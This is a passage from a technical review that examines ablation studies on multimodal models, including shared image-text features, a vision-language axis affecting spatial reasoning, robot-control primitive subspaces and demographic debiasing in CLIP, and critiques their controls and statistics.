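Dhimoïla and colleagues tested whether retrieval needs the single-modality features by setting them to zero and rebuilding each embedding from the bimodal ones. The table gives the percentage of images and captions for which the model ranked the right partner first among 256 candidates. The researchers trained the dictionaries on LAION, so the results on COCO also show whether the features carry over to new data.

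| Model | LAION, all features | LAION, bimodal only | COCO, original embeddings | COCO, all features | COCO, bimodal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 88.2 | 76.0 | 71 | 53.4 | 43.0 |
| CLIP, large | 90.9 | 89.1 | 74 | 56.6 | 53.6 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 95.2 | 93.3 | 77 | 61.7 | 57.5 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 96.4 | 96.4 | 81 | 67.8 | 63.3 |
| SigLIP | 90.7 | 90.1 | 81 | 63.6 | 58.1 |
| SigLIP2 | 30.7 | 31.3 | 81 | 63.6 | 60.0 |

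On LAION, retrieval barely declined in five of the six models, but it fell 12 points in the small CLIP model. On COCO, it fell between 3 and 10 points in every model. The claim in the paper's abstract that removal does no harm is therefore too strong, although the models clearly kept most of their ability to match images with text.

Rebuilding the embeddings from the dictionary did more damage than removing features from it. Reconstruction alone lowered COCO scores by 13 to 18 points. When the small CLIP model classified ImageNet photographs by class name, reconstruction reduced its accuracy from 60% to 35%, and removing features then reduced it to 34%. The autoencoder may have discarded information that the single-modality features would have helped to carry, so the result applies to the reconstructions and may not hold for the original embeddings.

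The removal closed most of the gap. In the small CLIP model, the distance between the averages fell from 0.72 to 0.04, and the nearest-neighbour test identified captions with 63% accuracy, where 50% would mean the two sets were indistinguishable. Subtracting the averages left the test's accuracy at 99% but raised LAION retrieval scores by about one point on average, while the removal lowered them by 2.6 points.

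Removal does so little damage partly because the strongest single-modality features behave like a constant. In CLIP, the strongest text-only features had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with one another and were never active together. Between them, they were active for 46% of a sample that was half text, so nearly every caption had exactly one of them active. Together they act as a text offset with slight variations, which has little effect on rankings. Some of the variations had recognisable content, such as news in the text-only features or electronic devices in the image-only ones.

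The bimodal features are also useful for editing image embeddings. Adding the text embedding of "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a ruby image should give roughly the embedding of a sapphire image, but the text embedding also adds its own offset. On a fashion dataset with requests of this kind, restricting the text to its bimodal features raised retrieval by 0.2 to 1.8 points. It also made the edited embeddings more like those of real images. In SigLIP2, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 99% to 61%.

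These results show that at least one dictionary has bimodal features that are nearly sufficient for retrieval, but not that every good dictionary does, so they don't settle the dispute with Papadimitriou and colleagues. In the surfboard example, both dictionaries describe the same embeddings. Deleting all single-modality features from the dictionary with A and B would leave nothing, while deleting them from the other would leave the photograph and caption identical.

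The equal-energy penalty may not be necessary. Dhimoïla and colleagues also trained other types of autoencoder on the small CLIP model, including BatchTopK, the type that Papadimitriou and colleagues used. Removing the single-modality features of an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary lowered retrieval by 5 points, compared with 12 points with the penalty. Yet pairs of these features accounted for about half of the dictionary's total bridge score. They contributed much of the similarity between matching images and texts but little to ranking, possibly because much of that similarity was common to all image-text pairs.

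Setting a feature to zero in the dictionary also differs from projecting its direction out. In the surfboard example, setting feature A to zero leaves captions unchanged because A is never active for them, but projecting A's direction out of the surfboard caption removes 76% of its surfboard content. Projecting out the direction of a feature that looks image-only can therefore heavily damage text representations.

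### Deleting coordinates and scoring each modality separately

Retrieval uses an image and a text together, so a lower score doesn't show which modality was degraded. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, scored the two separately. They used the 1,024 coordinates of a large CLIP model's embeddings as features, without a sparse autoencoder. For each coordinate, they divided its absolute value in the image embedding by the sum of its absolute values in the image and caption embeddings, then averaged this ratio over about 10,000 pairs. They labelled coordinates with unusually high averages image-dominant, those with unusually low averages text-dominant, and the rest cross-modal.

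They then set one group to zero and used the remaining coordinates to classify COCO images or texts with logistic regression. As a control, they deleted the same number of random coordinates.

| Coordinates deleted | Number | Image accuracy | Image accuracy, random control | Text accuracy | Text accuracy, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.6% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Image-dominant | 426 | 75.0% | 75.7% | 70.2% | 69.4% |
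| Text-dominant | 554 | 76.0% | 75.6% | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| Cross-modal | 44 | 76.9% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 71.0% |

Deleting image-dominant coordinates lowered image accuracy by 2.6 points, compared with 1.9 for random coordinates, so only 0.7 points of the loss are specific to the image-dominant group. Deleting text-dominant coordinates lowered text accuracy by 3.0 points, compared with 2.0 for random coordinates, a difference of 1.0. If the test set had 5,000 examples, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of 0.6 points, so confirming differences this small would require repeated random draws.

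Deleting each group of coordinates hurt its own modality more than deleting its random control did, and hurt the other modality less. This pattern across the table is more persuasive than any single margin, but it is a very weak double dissociation. Deleting more than half of all coordinates lowered scores by at most 3 points, which suggests that the information is spread redundantly over the embedding and that single coordinates are poor units for separating modalities.

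The cross-modal row can't show much, because it covers only 44 coordinates. The counts in the deletion test also don't fit Yan and colleagues' description of cross-modal features as the majority. Their stated rule classes every coordinate within one standard deviation of the mean as cross-modal, which would be about two thirds of the coordinates if the distribution were bell-shaped.

Their score also ignores signs. A coordinate that is +1 for every photograph and −1 for every caption separates the modalities perfectly, but it has an average ratio of one half and so counts as cross-modal.

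### Components that a language model can't use

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) reports that images and text about the same concept activated overlapping features in LLaVA 1.5, a generative VLM, but describes this evidence as qualitative and preliminary.

Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, tested the question by ablation. His models convert images or speech into vectors for a language model by means of a trained adapter. He computed the 100 leading principal components of the adapter's output and compared how much text and non-text inputs vary along each one:

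ρ = variance of text / variance of images or speech

Billa labels a component modality-specific if ρ is below 0.5, which means there was relatively little variation along it when the language model learned from text. He calls the other components text-aligned. He projected out each group in turn and measured the change in the language model's loss, which is lower when the model assigns the target text a higher probability. The table shows this change, with the share of variance removed in brackets.

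| Model | Input and encoder | Modality-specific removed | Text-aligned removed | Random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | Speech, Whisper | −1.4% (63.6%) | −0.3% (29.4%) | +0.3% (2.8%) |
| Qwen2-Audio | Speech, Whisper | −0.1% (97.6%) | +1.0% (1.8%) | +0.2% (0.1%) |
| Prismatic-DINOv2 | Images, DINOv2 | −11.1% (71.0%) | −0.07% (29.0%) | −5.1% (39.1%) |
| Prismatic-SigLIP | Images, SigLIP | −0.5% (24.6%) | −0.7% (36.2%) | −0.2% (10.6%) |

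In the first three models, whose encoders did not learn to match their inputs with text, the loss improved after Billa removed the modality-specific components. The improvement was large only in Prismatic-DINOv2, the one image model among them. In Prismatic-SigLIP, whose encoder did learn from image-text pairs, removing the text-aligned components helped slightly more than removing the modality-specific ones.

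Random removal also helped Prismatic-DINOv2, and the 5.1% improvement Billa measured is close to what we would expect if only the modality-specific components were harmful. These made up 53 of the model's 100 components, so a random selection of 53 contains about 28 of them, and removing it should give roughly half the full improvement, or about 5.9%. Removing the text-aligned components is a better test of whether removing almost anything would help. If only the amount of variance removed mattered, the loss would have fallen by about 4.5%, but it fell by just 0.07%.

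The two Prismatic models use the same type of adapter, language model and training procedure, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of the vision encoder. But their encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, differ in more than whether they learned from text, including in their training images. LLaVA could have provided a further test, since its CLIP encoder learned from text but nine modality-specific components still carried 71.9% of its adapter's variance. Billa did not include LLaVA in the ablation table.

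He explains the improvement by comparing the language model to a decoder built for a different signal, which responds to unfamiliar variation but not usefully. In one check, the loss was about as sensitive to small changes along modality-specific components as along text-aligned ones, so the modality-specific components do affect the output. The readout gives these components weight, but their contributions to the margin favour the wrong answer often enough that removing them helps. The projection also removes each component's average, so some of the improvement could come from deleting a constant offset. Repeating the test with the average left in place would separate the two effects.

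Billa's theory also sets a limit on how much usable information a model can lose, which grows with the language model's sensitivity multiplied by the distance between its text and non-text representations. He suggests using this product to rank models by how much information they lose, but it predicts the ranking poorly. On the same speech recordings, the product was 162 for Ultravox and 19 for Qwen2-Audio, yet a probe's accuracy at identifying the speaker fell by 8% within Ultravox's language model and by 39% within Qwen2-Audio's.

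The modality-specific components may be useful even if removing them lowers the loss. The loss measures how well the model predicts its target text, and captions rarely state exactly how many objects an image contains or how large they are. In the intact Prismatic-DINOv2, a probe on the language model's final layer could still predict the object count with 61% accuracy. Removing these components might improve captions but make the model worse at counting.

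Training can also change which directions are useful. Billa fine-tuned Ultravox's language model to name the emotion in a speaker's voice and left the encoder and adapter unchanged. Accuracy rose from 17.3%, about chance for six emotions, to 61.8%. The adapter's output already contained the information, but the language model had not learned to use it.

### Three meanings of "shared"

Researchers use "shared" to mean three different things about a feature: it is active for both images and text, it points the same way for both, or the model needs it for both. The table applies each meaning to four invented features.

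| Feature | Active for both? | Same direction in both? | Needed by both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surfboard direction for photographs and captions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feature A, active for surfboard photographs, with the near-parallel B for captions | No | Nearly | Yes, if researchers project out its direction |
| A coordinate that is +1 for photographs and −1 for captions | Yes | No | No |
| A feature with the same strength for every input | Yes | Yes | No |

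The last feature is a constant. It is active for both modalities and points the same way in both, but removing it does not change any ranking because it adds the same amount to every pair's score. When Dhimoïla and colleagues set their penalty too high, features appeared that were close to this case because they were active for every input.

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from these different meanings. Papadimitriou and colleagues are referring to activity when they say most features belong to one modality, but to direction when they describe bridges between modalities. Dhimoïla and colleagues define shared features by equal energy, a stricter version of activity, then test whether those features are enough for retrieval. Yan and colleagues compare absolute values, which measure activity but not direction. Billa compares variances, so a constant offset does not affect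 his ratio, and a component can vary equally in text and images but mean different things in each.

A shared direction matters for spillover only if both modalities need it, and none of the four studies demonstrates such a direction. Dhimoïla and colleagues show that bimodal features are nearly sufficient for matching images with text, but not that image-only and text-only tasks both depend on them. Yan and colleagues scored the modalities separately, but deleting their 44 cross-modal coordinates had almost no effect on either. Billa measured losses only for image or speech inputs. A direct test would be to project out the bimodal directions, score image classification and text classification separately, and compare both losses with those from removing single-modality directions of equal energy.

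## Selective damage to spatial reasoning and robot control

If training on images gives a language model directions that it also uses for text, removing those directions should damage some text-only tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten configurations of multimodal models from six families. Using only text questions, they compared spatial tasks, which people tend to solve by picturing a scene, with symbolic tasks, which people can solve by following rules. For example, a navigation question lists steps and turns and asks whether they lead back to the starting point. A Boolean question asks whether an expression such as "not (true and false)" is true.

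### The vision-language axis

The researchers removed a direction they call the vision-language axis, which is the difference between the model's average text and image representations, scaled to length 1. Chameleon-7B has a single embedding table for words and image tokens, so they averaged the word rows and image rows separately. For Qwen3-VL, they fed the model sequences that contained both text and an image, and averaged the activations at text and image positions separately in each layer. BAGEL and Janus-Pro have one pathway for understanding images and another for generating them, so they computed an axis for each pathway.

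They then removed the axis at various layers to find where spatial tasks lost the most accuracy relative to symbolic ones, and scored the models on 250 questions per task. The most sensitive layers were early in Chameleon-7B and Qwen3-VL but late in Liquid, BAGEL and Janus-Pro. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for six configurations. In the truth-telling task, the model must use people's statements about one another to work out who is lying.

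| Model | Layers | Spatial task | Change | Symbolic task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 5 | Navigation | −27.6 | Boolean expressions | +5.6 |
| Liquid | 27 | Navigation | −12.8 | Boolean expressions | +8.8 |
| Emu3 | 0–7 | Navigation | −41.6 | Boolean expressions | −20.8 |
| Chameleon-30B | 12–23 | Navigation | −33.6 | Boolean expressions | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0–8 | Coloured objects | −28.7 | Truth-telling | +1.3 |
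| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0–15 | Coloured objects | −82.0 | Truth-telling | +19.3 |

The Boolean figure for Emu3 follows from its navigation loss and the reported 20.8-point gap between the two tasks. Emu3 therefore lost accuracy on both tasks, though by different amounts, so the damage was not confined to spatial reasoning.

### What Chameleon-7B lost

The Chameleon-7B result, the study's main example, is hard to interpret. Navigation accuracy fell from 42.0% to 14.4%, but the questions are yes-or-no, so a model guessing without spatial information would score about 50%. At 14.4%, the model must have mostly given wrong answers or answers the program could not score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changes on such tasks partly reflect shifts in the kind of answer the model gives. In another run, removing the axis raised truth-telling accuracy from 21.3% to 46.0%, but the intact model had often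 given no answer.

The Boolean task is also a weak control. The intact model scored between 35% and 50% in different runs, no better than guessing, so it had little logical ability to lose. A test of whether arguments are logically valid is a more useful control. In a run on 27 tasks with 150 questions each, accuracy on this test rose from 84.0% to 86.7%. Navigation fell by 20.7 points in the same run, the largest loss of any task, and tracking three objects as they change places had the second largest loss, at 10.7 points.

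The 27.6-point navigation loss comes from the scan that identified layer 5 as the most sensitive. In a later experiment, removing the same direction at the same layer reduced navigation performance by only 13.2 points, from a baseline of 47.2%. The protocols differed, but picking the largest loss from a scan of many layers also tends to overstate the effect.

### Controls and graded losses

In Chameleon-7B, removing the axis produced a larger gap between navigation and Boolean expressions than removing any of 101 random directions. Because an ordinary random direction removes much less of the activation, the researchers also tested 20 random directions with matched energy. Removing the axis at layers 0 to 7 produced a gap of 15.2 points, compared with an average of −1.9 for the matched controls (standard deviation 3.6). This is good evidence that the direction itself matters, but it does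 not show that the direction carries spatial information, because a direction that controls how the model answers navigation questions could pass the same test.

The researchers also checked whether the damage was greater on tasks that were more spatial. Four language models rated how much each task relies on imagining a scene, from 0 to 5, and two people rated the tasks independently as a check. Navigation scored 5, relative position 3.5, coloured objects 3, the order of events 2, dates 1.5, judgements about causes 1, and Boolean expressions 0.

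After adjusting for each task's initial accuracy, Chameleon-7B's change in accuracy was 5.7 points lower for each additional point on this scale. Six of seven configurations showed a trend in the same direction, from 1.6 points in BAGEL to 7.3 in Qwen3-VL-32B. Each regression includes at most seven tasks, so a single task can strongly affect the slope. Zhang and colleagues present the trends as descriptive and do not claim joint significance.

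### Comparison with text-only models

To test whether multimodal training had created the effect, the researchers removed Chameleon-7B's axis from LLaMA-7B, a text-only language model. Navigation fell by 2.0 points, compared with 27.2 in Chameleon-7B, and no task changed by more than 3.3 points. They conclude that multimodal training introduced Chameleon-7B's dependence on this axis.

That conclusion assumes that the same direction has the same meaning in both models. Separately trained networks can store the same information in unrelated directions, as the bilingual experiment showed. LLaMA-7B might therefore use a different direction for navigation and be unaffected by removing Chameleon's. Zhang and colleagues similarly expect transfers between unrelated model families to have no effect by default. A fairer comparison would use a direction learned from LLaMA-7B's own activations, for instance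 by contrasting navigation questions with Boolean ones.

The Qwen models allow a better comparison because their multimodal and text-only versions are closely related. Removing an axis found in Qwen2.5-VL from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B produced a gap of 18.5 points between spatial and symbolic losses. Removing an axis found in Qwen3-VL-8B from the text-only Qwen3-8B produced a gap of about 34 points, slightly more than the 30 points in Qwen3-VL-8B itself, but also lowered accuracy on every task by about five points.

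The researchers infer that multimodal training strengthened and cleaned up a structure that the language model already had. The Qwen3 figures are better evidence of cleanup than of strengthening. Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained only on text, already depended on the direction that distinguishes text from images, so that direction's role in reasoning may not come from training on images.

### Exceptions among the Qwen models

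In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the axis barely affected navigation, the task that gave the clearest result in other models. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the coloured-objects task with the truth-telling task. This model was also the exception to the graded trend, as its losses became slightly smaller as tasks became more spatial. Its results therefore depend heavily on which two tasks are compared.

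The damage also depended on which layers were ablated and which images were used to compute the axis. Removing the axis at layers 0 to 8 lowered accuracy on coloured objects by 28.7 points, but removing it at layer 8 alone lowered accuracy by 75.7 points, so the effects at different layers must partly cancel. The original axis was computed from images of random pixels. An axis computed from real photographs was nearly identical at layer 8 (cosine similarity 0.999), yet removing it at layers 0 to 8 lowered accuracy by 78 points. The two axes differed substantially in layers 0 to 5, where the text and image averages were close together and the direction between them was poorly defined.

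The best evidence of spatial damage in Qwen3-VL-8B comes from perspective-taking questions, which ask how a described scene would look from another position. Accuracy fell from 59.3% to 27.3% on easy questions and from 68.7% to 26.0% on hard ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model still gave a complete answer almost every time. Removing random directions changed accuracy by at most four percentage points.

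However, the same axis also supports some non-spatial reasoning. In a task that required tracking objects' colours as someone repainted them, removing the axis lowered accuracy from 100% to 79.3% with three changes and from 96.0% to 44.0% with twelve. The twelve-change loss is larger than either perspective-taking loss. The length of the reasoning cannot explain all the damage, though, because perspective taking requires no sequence of updates.

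In Qwen3-VL-32B, the removal also impaired the binding of visual attributes, which here means matching colours and materials to objects in a written description. Accuracy on this task fell from 100% to 29%, but stayed at 100% when the researchers removed random directions instead. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy fell only from 100% to 96%. Since the coloured-objects task also depends on matching colours to objects, the larger model's failure on that task is not necessarily a failure of spatial reasoning.

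Its navigation results conflict. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 57.3% in one test but rose by 39.3 points in another. The tests must have had different baselines, because a 39.3-point rise from 70.7% would exceed 100%.

Missing answers explain some of the large model's other losses. On easy paper-folding questions, accuracy and the share of questions with a complete answer both fell from 89% to 50%, which suggests that the model remained accurate whenever it finished. On easy mental-rotation questions, accuracy fell from 78% to 23%, while the share with a complete answer fell only from 77% to 40%, so many of the completed answers must have been wrong.

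### A poorly estimated axis in Chameleon-30B

In Chameleon-30B, removing a task axis, the difference between the model's average activations on navigation and Boolean questions, produced a 16.7-point gap between those two tasks. Seven earlier attempts based on the difference between text and images, using different layers, strengths and ranks, had failed to produce selective damage, which made the model look like a counterexample at first.

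To check that the axis was not specific to the questions that produced it, they tested it on three other spatial tasks and two controls, and found a gap of 6.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 12.4). This is weak evidence of spatial damage because scores on the spatial tasks hardly changed (0.0, −1.2 and +0.4 points). The gap came mainly from a 9.6-point improvement on one of the controls, judgements about causes.

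Zhang and colleagues first estimated the vision-language axis from the embedding table or made-up sequences of image tokens, and removing it had not worked. They later passed actual images through Chameleon's own image tokenizer and averaged the resulting activations. Removing the axis estimated this way at layers 12 to 23 produced the 33.6-point loss in the table. The earlier attempts had failed because they estimated the direction poorly, so Zhang and colleagues withdrew their initial conclusion that the larger model had separated spatial reasoning from the difference between text and images.

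Removing the new estimate also caused selective damage in Chameleon-7B, and so did removing the task axis. Both were nearly perpendicular to the original axis, so navigation in this model depends on more than one direction, even though removing one is enough to disrupt it.

### Understanding and generation pathways

In BAGEL, removing half of the activation's component along the generation axis lowered spatial scores by 16.8 points more than control scores. For the understanding axis, this gap was −10.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Removing the 16 leading components from the understanding pathway lowered spatial scores by 19.7 points and control scores by 32.3. The researchers conclude that generation training compresses spatial information into one direction that can be removed selectively, while the understanding pathway mixes this information with more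 general abilities.

The generation axis is selective only in a limited sense. In an experiment at the same strength, removing it reduced navigation from 58.0% to 3.6%, but also lowered the average on the controls from 77.6% to 44.0%. Accuracy on a separate set of school mathematics problems fell by 53.6 points. Among the benchmarks that the study groups as spatial, the largest loss, 43.2 points, was on questions about people's motives.

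BAGEL's generation axis also contained about half of the activation's energy, so the random controls at the same strength removed less than a thousandth as much energy. The researchers ran energy-matched controls only on the Chameleon models. Most of the component along BAGEL's axis was the same for every input. After they subtracted the average activation, the share of energy along the axis fell to between 0.4% and 3.2%. Repeating the ablation with the average left in place would show how much of the damage came from deleting this constant component.

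The division was less clear in Janus-Pro. Its generation axis produced a gap of 8.0 points in the main test. But in a run on 27 tasks, removing the generation axis lowered navigation by 28.7 points, and removing the understanding axis lowered it by 24.0. Some of this model's scores are also suspicious. When an early version of the ablation made the model answer "Yes" to every navigation question, the scoring program recorded 98.4% accuracy.

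### Information that a probe can read but the model may not use

Zhang and colleagues compared how accurately a probe could classify questions using each axis with the effect of removing that axis. In BAGEL's understanding pathway, a probe using only the component along the axis distinguished navigation questions from Boolean ones with 73% accuracy, but removing the axis caused no selective damage. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the same kind of probe was only 54% accurate, while probes on random directions averaged 82.5%, yet removing the axis did far more damage than removing those random directions.

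The tasks use different words, so a probe can easily tell them apart without detecting spatial information. The researchers therefore trained further probes on navigation questions alone. Across all ten configurations, these probes predicted whether the endpoint was ahead of or behind the start with 82.5% to 90.4% accuracy, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer.

Emu3 had the highest probe accuracy but answered only 12% to 18% of these questions correctly. The researchers infer that it represents the endpoint but does not use it. Their evidence does not settle this, because in every model except Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, the endpoint probes worked best at the embedding layer, before the model had done much computation. Those probes may have detected words such as "forward" and "backward" rather than a position the model had computed.

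An attempt to restore the removed information was also inconclusive. After removing the axis at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, the researchers added a fixed amount of it at layer 6 and recovered 8.0 of the 13.2 points lost. Adding the same amount along random directions recovered an average of 6.8 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so the recovery may not depend on this particular direction.

### Why this is a single dissociation

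Zhang and colleagues describe unequal losses on spatial and symbolic tasks as a double dissociation. By the standard used in studies of brain damage, this is a single dissociation, because they remove one axis and compare two kinds of task. Random controls cannot rule out that spatial reasoning is more fragile, because the removed axis could be unusually important to both kinds of task while symbolic tasks tolerate its loss better.

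A second ablation would have to impair symbolic reasoning and spare spatial reasoning in the same model. Researchers could learn a direction from pairs of Boolean expressions that differ in an intermediate step but have the same final answer, so the direction does not just separate "true" from "false". They could then remove that direction and test the model on new Boolean questions and on perspective taking. Qwen3-VL-32B would be a better choice than Chameleon-7B because it answers 88% of Boolean questions correctly and performs well above chance on perspective taking.

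The Janus-Pro results contain something closer to a double dissociation because they include two ablations:

| Axis removed | Logical deduction with five objects | Order of events |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | −24.0 | −1.3 |
| Understanding | +1.3 | −13.3 |

But this pair was found by looking through 27 tasks, which form 351 possible pairs. Ablating the generation axis also lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on the same kind of logical deduction with three objects, and by 3.3 points with seven. If the two pathways supported different kinds of reasoning, closely related tasks should respond alike. A convincing test would require choosing the tasks in advance and repeating both ablations on new questions.

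Selective damage to spatial reasoning also appears when the model is given images. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-More, which combines a CLIP image encoder with a Llama language model. They used sparse autoencoders to find features whose directions had changed during multimodal training and that became more active on spatial questions. They then removed one feature's direction at a time from the text tokens, leaving the image tokens unchanged.

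Removing each of the six features the researchers highlight lowered accuracy by 8.0 to 15.5 points on questions about the matching relation, such as "above" or "left of", and by less than one point on general visual questions. Removing random features from the same layers changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.1 points. The highlighted features' losses probably overstate the typical effect, because the researchers highlight the features with the largest losses and tested each one on examples that strongly activated it. They could look for a double dissociation within spatial reasoning by removing the "above" feature and testing "left of", then doing the reverse.

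### Reusable movements in robot control

Researchers can use robot control to test whether a model reuses the same subspace in new tasks. In *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They trained two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5, on assembly tasks divided into four basic actions, or primitives: pick, insert, remove and place. They label the figures that plot their main results "illustrative pending verification", so the numbers are provisional.

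The researchers left six combinations of objects and actions out of training. For example, the training data showed a USB connector being removed and placed, but never picked up or inserted. They then tested few-shot transfer by adding visual features from three demonstrations of the new task to the model's prompt, without changing its weights.

They then trained a probe to identify the current primitive from the activation at layer 24. The probe has one weight vector for each of the four primitives, and they removed the subspace that these vectors span. As a control, they removed random four-dimensional subspaces and averaged the results over ten draws. The table shows the success rate on new tasks in simulation.

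| Condition | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, no demonstrations | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Intact, three demonstrations | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Random subspace removed, three demonstrations | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Primitive subspace removed, three demonstrations | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Removing the primitive subspace took away almost all the benefit of the demonstrations in both models. In OpenVLA, removing two dimensions lowered success to 0.46, while removing eight or sixteen did little more damage than removing four. The random control removed the same number of dimensions but not the same amount of energy, so the comparison may exaggerate how special the primitive subspace is.

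On tasks from the training distribution, by contrast, removing the primitive subspace lowered success only from 0.84 to 0.79. The higher initial success rate probably does not explain the smaller drop. If attempts succeed when their margin is positive, and margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average margin fell by 0.19 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.83 for OpenVLA on new tasks.

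This asymmetry suggests that the models have more than one way to choose an action. For a familiar task, a model may have learned to associate a particular object and instruction with a movement, and that association would still work without a general representation of "insert". To insert an unfamiliar connector, the model may need to reuse what it learned from inserting other objects, and the primitive subspace could carry that information.

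The models' activations are consistent with this explanation. In OpenVLA trained on separate primitives, activations for the same action on different objects had an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.43 when it was trained on whole tasks. The model trained on primitives was also better at new combinations of known actions. But on a new task that required turning a screw, an action missing from its training, it succeeded in only 8% of attempts after five demonstrations, compared with 14% for the model trained on whole tasks. Singh and colleagues suggest that it mapped the new movement onto one of its existing categories.

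However, the comparison between familiar and new tasks is confounded because the models performed the familiar tasks without demonstrations but received three demonstrations for the new ones. Removing the subspace might therefore impair their ability to use demonstrations rather than their ability to recombine actions. Testing both kinds of task with and without demonstrations would separate these explanations.

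The experiment also removed the directions for all four primitives together, so it cannot show whether the actions depend on one another. To test this, researchers could remove a direction for "insert" and measure picking and placing, then remove a direction for "pick" and measure insertion with the object already in the robot's grip, since the robot would otherwise have to pick it up first.

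## Side effects of removing bias, hallucination and object concepts

Engineers remove subspaces to make models fairer or to stop them describing objects that aren't in a picture. Related methods stop image generators from drawing particular things. Papers on these methods usually report how much the unwanted behaviour declines and an average score for everything else. That average can stay level when a drop in one category is offset by a gain in another, so results for individual categories are more informative.

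### Editing coordinates or subspaces

Zhao and colleagues developed their debiasing method in response to SFID, an earlier method that edits individual coordinates of a VLM's embeddings. SFID trains a classifier to predict an attribute such as gender and finds the 100 coordinates that matter most to the classifier's predictions. It then replaces each with a neutral value, the coordinate's average over the images the classifier was least sure about.

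Zhao and colleagues tested SFID on CLIP's 512-dimensional embeddings of faces and found that it removes very little information about race, gender and age. After SFID replaced 100 coordinates, new probes for each attribute lost only about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The important coordinates also changed with the data. Only 40 of the top 100 coordinates for gender in one collection of photographs were in the top 100 in another.

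They also object that different attributes use the same coordinates, so neutralising one attribute disturbs the others. Of their top 100 coordinates, gender and race shared 37, age and gender shared 31, and age and race shared 20. But two random sets of 100 coordinates out of 512 would share about 20, so the counts are evidence that gender is entangled with race and age, but not that age and race are entangled with each other.

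Their own method learns a subspace by repeated probing and projects it out. It then adds back a neutral average within that subspace, taken only from images on which a classifier was unsure. This is otherwise much like the ablation that keeps the mean. Compared with plain projection, adding the average back raised accuracy at recognising people's occupations by 0.3 to 1.3 points and barely changed the differences between demographic groups.

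### Removing each attribute in turn

Zhao and colleagues repeated their age experiment for race and gender, training new probes for all three attributes after each removal. The probes measure what information remains in the embeddings, not how well CLIP performs its tasks. The first row gives the probes' accuracy on intact embeddings, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Subspace removed | Race | Gender | Age |
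|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 94.7% | 60.2% |
| Race, 5 directions | −44.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Gender, 5 directions | +0.1 | −27.0 | −0.1 |
| Age, 5 directions | −1.8 | −0.7 | −30.2 |
| Race, 10 directions | −52.3 | −26.3 | −12.8 |
| Gender, 10 directions | 0.0 | −35.4 | −0.5 |
| Age, 10 directions | −40.6 | −39.2 | −30.6 |

Removing five directions produces a double dissociation between every pair of attributes (race, gender and age). With ten, only removing the gender subspace leaves the other two intact. A researcher would therefore conclude that CLIP stores the three attributes separately after testing only rank 5, but that race and age are thoroughly entangled after testing only rank 10.

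Removing ten age directions damaged gender more than removing ten gender directions did (39.2 points versus 35.4). Zhao and colleagues attribute the extra damage at rank 10 to later directions being more entangled with other attributes. Repeated probing could produce such directions, because once the main age signal is gone, the next classifier has to rely on weaker cues, which in photographs of faces may include gender and race. However, this can't be the whole explanation, because the later gender directions did not pick up race or age in the same way.

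### Fairness gains in use

Zhao and colleagues removed five directions for practical tasks, including recognising 52 occupations in photographs and finding photographs that match captions reworded to leave out gender. The table compares the intact models with versions treated with SFID or subspace projection. Lower values are better. XVLM is another model that matches images with text.

| Model | Occupation gap: intact | SFID | Subspace | Retrieval skew: intact | SFID | Subspace |
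|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 11.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0.188 | 0.141 | 0.118 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 11.6 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.070 |
| XVLM | 11.7 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.236 | 0.203 | 0.186 |

The occupation gap is hard to interpret. The paper defines it as the difference between two groups in how often the model predicts an occupation, averaged over all 52 occupations. But each group's predictions add up to 100%, so this average cannot exceed 3.8 points. The reported values are probably differences in accuracy instead. The paper also reports only the average gap, which could fall even if the gap for some occupations grew.

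Retrieval skew measures how much the make-up of the top 100 images differs from that of the whole collection. A skew of 0.188 means one group is over-represented by about 21%, and a skew of 0.118 means about 13%.

The paper's abstract reports an average fairness improvement of 18.5% across four metrics, but the paper doesn't show how this was calculated. The baseline is probably the intact models, because the improvement over SFID is mostly much smaller. In the table, subspace projection improves on SFID by 1 to 2% on the occupation gap and by 6 to 17% on retrieval skew. The differences in the occupation gap are well within the statistical uncertainty of about 0.8 points.

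The effect on accuracy varied between tasks and models. Occupation accuracy fell by 0.4 points in the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, 0.9 in the ViT-B/32 version and 1.4 in XVLM. The share of captions for which the model ranked the right photograph first rose by 0.8 points in the ViT-B/32 version but fell by 1.6 in XVLM.

The method also helped image generators, though it was much better at correcting wrong genders than at reducing stereotypes. When a prompt specified a man or a woman, the generator SDXL drew the wrong gender in 2.4% of images before the edit and 0.8% after it. When the prompt named only a profession, the more common gender made up 83.3% of the images on average, and the edit lowered this to 78.7%. An unbiased generator would score about 62%, since ten random images rarely split evenly, so the edit removed only about a fifth of the excess over that level.

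### How many directions to remove

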